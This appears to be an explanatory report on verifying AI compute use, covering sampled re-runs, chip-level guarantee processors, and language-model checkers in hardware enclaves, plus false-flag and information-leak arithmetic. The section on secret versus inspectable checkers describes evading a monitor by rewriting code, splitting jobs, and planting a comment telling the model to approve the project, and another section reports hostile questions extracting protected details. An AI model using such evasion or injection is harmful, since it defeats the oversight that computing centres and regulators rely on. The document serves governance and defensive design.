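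Checking a workload's use calls for judgement, unlike DNA screening, which looks for matches on a list. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes re-running samples of the work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting a second processor beside each AI chip to sign receipts. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) reports running a language model in a hardware enclave, where it could judge a workload's use privately.

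| Design | What the checker receives | What comes out | What both sides must trust | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running samples | Code, data, models and saved intermediate results | Whether the owner's account is accurate, and whether the work passes agreed tests | A small cluster that both sides have secured | Researchers have studied parts of it; important problems remain open |
| Signed receipts | Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip | A signed claim, such as "below the computing limit" | The second processor, its sealed case and its supply chain | No working prototype |
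| Language model as judge | Documents and a question in ordinary words | A short answer, screened for secrets | The hardware enclave and the model's judgement | Prototype, not yet tried on computing jobs |

### Re-running samples of declared work

Baker and colleagues write about agreements between rival states, and about projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Their report describes six layers of verification: security features inside the chips, devices that record traffic between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. The layers are largely independent, so if a cheat defeats one, another may still detect the cheating.

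A verifier has to establish that the declared work happened as described, that it followed the rules, that the known machines did nothing else on a large scale, and that there are no large hidden machines. A cheat will fake whichever of these is easiest to fake.

Re-running samples of the training addresses the first. The developer saves copies of the model during training and records what happened between them. The verifier randomly picks some of the intervals between copies. For each interval, a trusted cluster repeats the training from one saved copy to the next and checks that its result approximately matches the developer's.

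Suppose the hospital group's training run has 1,000 intervals and its account of 50 of them is false. If the verifier re-runs k intervals, the chance of hitting at least one false one is roughly

1 − 0.95^k

which is 64 per cent for 20 intervals and 95 per cent for 60. Re-running 60 adds about 6 per cent to the computing cost. But if only one interval is false, the chance of finding it with 60 is just 6 per cent. Small additions can matter, as the $80 of extra training that restored a protein model's knowledge of viruses showed. A cheat might also invent records that re-run correctly even though the original training never took place, and researchers are still working on tests for this.

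The cluster has to satisfy two parties who distrust each other. The verifier supplies, secures and operates the chips, so it can trust the result. The developer controls the room around them, watches every outgoing connection, supervises the operators and checks that nobody leaves with a storage device, so it knows how much information has left.

Once the developer's account of the work has passed, the same cluster can test whether the work follows the rules, for example by searching the training data for prohibited biological sequences. This would catch a developer who truthfully declares work that breaks the rules and hopes nobody notices.

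Baker and colleagues think states could eventually make the technical layers work, but expect determined cheats to get around them until research advances substantially. Whistleblowing and interviews need no new technology, so they could start sooner, but they depend on how many people know about the work. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 names 287 contributors, and Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini names 1,254. A university project might have only five contributors, all chosen by the same professor.

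### A second processor that signs receipts

Petrie and colleagues' report, commissioned by the British research funding agency ARIA, puts the checker next to the AI chip. A sealed case would hold the chip and a "guarantee processor", which has access to all the data and instructions passing in and out. A receipt would come about like this:

1. The guarantee processor records the facts that matter for a particular claim, such as the number of operations in a training run.
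2. It signs them with a secret key stored inside the case.
3. The processors on all the chips involved combine their records into one claim, for example that a model used fewer than 10²³ operations. The exact number stays secret.
4. The verifier checks the signature.

If someone tries to open the case, the device erases its keys and can no longer sign anything. Owners could also choose a version that permanently disables the AI chip.

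A receipt about the hospital model's training would not show how people used the model afterwards, but the design could also control that use. The guarantee processor could encrypt the finished model so that it runs only on certain other chips, with agreed safeguards in place. The hospital group could then let clinics run its one-patient-at-a-time forecasting service on their own machines, instead of keeping the model in-house.

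The processor's software could enforce rules set by the chip's owner, a regulator or a group of states. It could also require regular updates, perhaps every three months, and block the chip if one doesn't arrive. The drawback for the owner of a national supercomputer is that whoever issued the updates could in effect switch it off.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is technically feasible, although early ones may be less secure and support only simple rules. Ansari is more cautious and puts counting operations on the chip at the third step of a four-step readiness scale, for ideas that are plausible but lack a working prototype. Nobody has published an estimate of how much a guarantee processor would slow down the AI chip.

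Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and another four years to deploy them widely. If a firm started now, the mechanisms would become common between mid-2032 and late 2034. The UK plans to finish its twentyfold expansion of the AI Research Resource by 2030, so it will probably buy most of the chips for it before then.

### A language model as private judge

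The first two designs mostly check code, data and quantities. A project's application is written in ordinary language, and someone has to compare the application with the code. A language model can attempt the comparison, but whoever runs the model would normally see everything it reads.

Purely cryptographic methods could hide the documents, but they are far too slow. One that Duddu and He cite takes about five minutes to produce a single token with a model of 7 billion parameters. They use a hardware enclave instead, in five steps:

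1. One party sends its confidential documents to the enclave in encrypted form, and another sends a question.
2. A language model drafts an answer. It has had extra training to resist questions designed to extract secrets.
3. A second model compares the draft with a list of protected details. If it finds one, it rewrites the answer without it.
4. The enclave signs fingerprints of the models, the inputs and the answer, so the parties can confirm which model answered which question.
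5. The screened answer leaves.

Duddu and He tested this with three small open models on one H100. In a reading-comprehension task, they used hostile questions to try to extract protected details. Without the extra protection, two of the models revealed them every time and the third 59 per cent of the time. With it, all three did so 1 to 3 per cent of the time. The answers stayed almost as accurate, though one model did clearly worse in a different task, which was to find categories that several lists had in common. A normal answer took 2 to 3 seconds, screening added about 9, and a rewrite added another 29.

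The leakage figures are probably too low. An automatic tool chose the protected details by looking for names, places, dates, email addresses and phone numbers, so revealing an unpublished mutation or a new training method would not count as a leak. Duddu and He also used the same kind of model, Qwen3-8B, to screen the answers and to judge whether they leaked, so both steps may have missed the same leaks.

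Searching large collections is also slow, because the system reads every record to hide which ones are relevant. At 1.9 seconds per record, reading the hospital group's 200,000 patient records would take more than four days, although a single pass can answer several questions.

None of the tests involved asking a model whether a computing job fitted its stated purpose. *Auditor in a box*, a blog post with a working demonstration, comes closer to this. Two parties sign a plan that fixes the inputs, the steps and the output, and an open language model carries it out in a hardware enclave. In one example, a user uploads her chat messages, and an AI company is allowed to learn only what share of them are about work. The demonstration isn't secure yet, because anyone can sign in as both parties. It also hasn't been tested against a real opponent.

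A similar arrangement already works for fixed tests. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that runs safety benchmarks in hardware enclaves when the model's owner and the auditor don't trust each other. But benchmarks have a scoring rule, and there is none for deciding whether a project is COVID-19 research. Neither side in the dispute over Foresight had a reason to accept a language model's reading of the agreement.

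### When the checker is wrong

Suppose a computing centre runs 10,000 jobs a year and 10 of them are misuse. Its checker catches 90 per cent of misuse and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else. It will flag

0.9 × 10 + 0.01 × 9,990 ≈ 9 + 100 = 109 jobs,

and only 9 of these flags, about 8 per cent, will be right. If every flag lets a person open the job, about 100 innocent projects a year lose their confidentiality.

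The checker is still useful, because inspecting 109 jobs at random would find only 0.1 cases of misuse on average. Catching the last 10 per cent of misuse would barely increase the share of flags that are correct, but reducing the false-flag rate to 0.1 per cent would raise that share to almost half.

The centre can also put more steps between the first flag and a human reader. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier with ambiguous evidence should start by asking for clarification, then investigate narrowly, and only later demand more intrusive checks or a pause. Here is how that might work for the 109 flags, with invented success rates for the second and third stages:

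| Stage | Misuse still under suspicion | Innocent jobs still under suspicion | Does a person see the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First checker | 9 | 100 | No |
| Slower checker with the full application, which keeps 90% of misuse and 20% of innocent jobs | 8 | 20 | No |
| Researcher's explanation, checked in the enclave, after which 90% of misuse and 25% of innocent jobs remain | 7 | 5 | No |
| Inspection by a person | 7 | 5 | Yes, for these 12 jobs |

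A person reads 5 innocent projects instead of 100, but the centre misses three cases of misuse instead of one. That seems worthwhile for ordinary breaches of the rules. For a job that might help someone build a weapon, the centre could instead send every flag straight to a cleared specialist.

The second stage helps only if its mistakes differ from those of the first. If both checkers use similar language models, they will probably misclassify the same jobs, and many more than 20 innocent jobs will remain. A second checker of a different type, or one with more information, would be better.

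For the third stage, *Auditor in a box* proposes that the flagged party supply evidence to clear itself. Suppose the checker flags a score called "virulence" in the hospital group's code. The group could point to a passage in its approved protocol that defines the score as days spent in hospital, and the checker could confirm this without showing anyone the code. A public log would record each appeal and its outcome, so people couldn't try one excuse after another unnoticed.

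The post is too optimistic in arguing that a wrongly flagged party will always have evidence to clear itself, at least when the question is about purpose. For the team that retrained protein models on Isambard-AI, the best evidence of good intentions was outside the machine, so a checker that saw only the job would have been right to remain suspicious.

### How a one-word verdict can leak

A yes-or-no answer contains at most one bit of information, but whoever chooses the questions can collect many bits. Suppose a drug company is studying one of a million known compounds and wants to keep its choice secret. Someone could ask whether the compound is in the first half of the list, then whether it is in the first half of the compounds that remain, and so on. Twenty answers are enough to identify it, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576.

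*Auditor in a box* limits each run to one bit and suggests that an auditor might receive one bit a week. That is still 52 bits a year if the auditor can change the question each time. A fixed question reveals much less. If a verdict comes out as "flag" with probability p, the information in it is on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

In the example above, the first checker flags 1.09 per cent of jobs, so each verdict reveals about 0.09 bits of information. The parties should therefore agree on the questions before the job begins, limit how many there are and require both parties to sign any change.

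Even a one-bit answer can reveal too much if the question is badly chosen, such as "Is this named person in the HIV dataset?" *Auditor in a box* therefore includes a check on the question itself, which blocks anything outside the agreed scope.

The random noise of differential privacy doesn't solve the problem for a verdict on a single job. For privacy level ε, the checker could report the true answer with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε) and otherwise report the opposite. The verdict would be right only 52.5 per cent of the time if ε is 0.1, barely better than chance, and 73 per cent of the time if ε is 1. Each further question also weakens the protection. Noise works better for totals, such as the number of flagged jobs across all projects in a year.

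The verdict can also leak through its timing. A language model takes longer to write a longer answer, so an observer could estimate the answer's length from the time it takes. Duddu and He make their model produce the same number of tokens every time and then discard the padding. A host that can watch a job's power use might learn more, but their study doesn't cover attacks of that kind.

### Secret and inspectable checkers

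If researchers can inspect the checker, they can confirm that it looks only for what they agreed to, but they can also learn how to evade it. Someone who plans to misuse the machine could run the same open model at home, rewrite the code until it passes, and submit only that version. They might rename variables, split the work into innocent-looking jobs, or add a comment telling the language model to approve the project. The checker in the example might then catch 90 per cent of careless people who misuse the machine but almost none of the careful ones.

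A secret checker is harder to practise evading, but researchers have to trust that it checks only what it is supposed to. The ministry could add a question about unpublished drug targets or a scientist's political views, and the researchers would still see only "pass" or "flag". They would also struggle to contest a mistake without knowing why the checker flagged their work.

Baker and colleagues suggest limiting what a secret test can do. The developer can confirm that the test releases only a pass or fail result, and the agreed program can let the test run the model but not read its weights. *Auditor in a box* offers two other compromises. The parties could approve several open models and choose one at random for each check, so that a trick has to work on all of them. Each side could also add its own secret filter to detect attempts to manipulate the model, provided that the filter has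 read-only access and can send out very little.

It would make sense for a public computing centre to publish the rules and keep some of the test questions secret. An independent reviewer could read the secret questions in advance and record a digital fingerprint of them. If a researcher later complained, the reviewer could use the fingerprint to check whether the questions had changed.

### Why specialists disagree

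*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) gives the most hopeful account of these methods. Gloria Z wrote the essay during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on risks from advanced AI. The essay argues that an auditor can verify that every request passes through approved safety filters inside a hardware enclave, without anyone reading users' data. Companies already sell private AI services built on enclaves, so they have a commercial reason to fix many of the problems this kind of monitoring faces.

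One of those services processes WhatsApp messages in enclaves so that even its owner, Meta, can't read them. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes several flaws that broke this guarantee, which Meta fixed before launch. The flaws often came from inputs that the hardware did not measure, such as settings that changed how the approved software behaved.

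Gloria Z considers bugs like these fixable and two other problems harder. One is the need to trust the few companies that put the signing keys into the chips. The other is that a valid report from one enclave doesn't rule out a second, unreported job on the same machine. In a data centre with 10,000 processors, unreported jobs using 1 per cent of the computing capacity could perform 10²⁴ operations in roughly 100 days.

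Ansari also differs from Petrie and colleagues on how secure the hardware has to be. Petrie and colleagues want a case that resists tampering even by a government. Ansari thinks it is enough for tampering to leave evidence that inspectors will find, as in nuclear verification. This lower standard is more realistic for a university, which would lose its funding and reputation if inspectors found a broken seal.

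Some readers of the essay also object on political grounds, fearing that governments would use "privacy-preserving" monitoring as a first step towards ordinary monitoring. This would be easy, because changing a classifier's instructions can make it look for political opinions instead of weapons research. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* answers that any change of scope should require a new signature from the people being monitored. This protects a large customer who can go elsewhere, but a doctoral student who needs the country's only suitable supercomputer will probably agree to any change the centre asks for.

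Another objection is lock-in. Manufacturers have used similar hardware locks to control copying and to stop owners from installing their own software. A centre that accepts chips that enforce rules may find it hard to change supplier, run unapproved software or reject a new rule. Petrie and colleagues require open designs, which would reduce dependence on one company. Requiring several parties to agree to a rule would also make it harder to abuse, though slower to correct.

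### What a university supercomputer would need

Most of these designs assume a few huge projects and an owner who may be hiding whole data centres. A public research computer has hundreds of small projects, and its host knows where all the machines are. Baker and colleagues note that a verifier checking only narrower claims can skip some of the four tasks, and a university could leave out the search for secret machines.

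Small jobs are harder to account for. If a method for adding up Isambard-AI's work had a 1 per cent margin of error, about 1,300 processor-hours a day could go uncounted, enough for more than 30 runs like the $80 retraining of the protein model. To catch jobs that small, the centre would have to check each job as it starts instead of looking for a gap in the total.

In a FRIDGE tenancy, that means the checker has to be part of the system that launches jobs. Otherwise the operator could submit one job for checking and run another alongside it. Bristol could require the machines it lends to start with approved launch software, and use attestation to confirm that they did. Bristol would not need to see patients' records, but the hosting agreement would have to allow the checker's verdicts to leave the tenancy and specify who receives them.

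A first check could require little computing. If a language model took 12 seconds for each job, as in Duddu and He's test on short passages, 10,000 jobs a year would keep one processor busy for about 33 hours. Real projects contain much more code and would take longer, but staff time would probably still cost more than computing, because people would have to write rules for hundreds of projects, answer appeals and keep the checker up to date. The centre could use one standard plan for ordinary work and negotiate separate ones for projects with hazardous data.

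The ministry would also have to decide what the checker should look for. "No misuse" is too vague. "The job uses only the approved datasets" is easy to check but misses most of what the ministry cares about. "The job does not train a model to rank viral sequences by severity" is closer to the ministry's concern, but it might rule out the hospital group's own project, whose model could rank sequences this way as a side effect. The people who approve projects would have to write conditions that a checker can apply, and accept that a person would still have to answer some questions.

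For the few jobs that reach human inspection, the inspector could work inside the TRE under the same rules as its researchers, so patients' records would not have to leave. The inspector should neither work for the hospital group nor compete with its scientists.

Before relying on a checker, a centre could test it on past projects whose purposes its staff already know and whose owners agree to take part. Specialists could add harmless imitations of misuse, including some by people who had practised evading the checker. The trial would show how often the checker catches misuse and how often it wrongly flags honest projects at that centre. Before allowing flagged projects' files to be opened, the centre could use these rates to estimate how many honest projects would lose their confidentiality.
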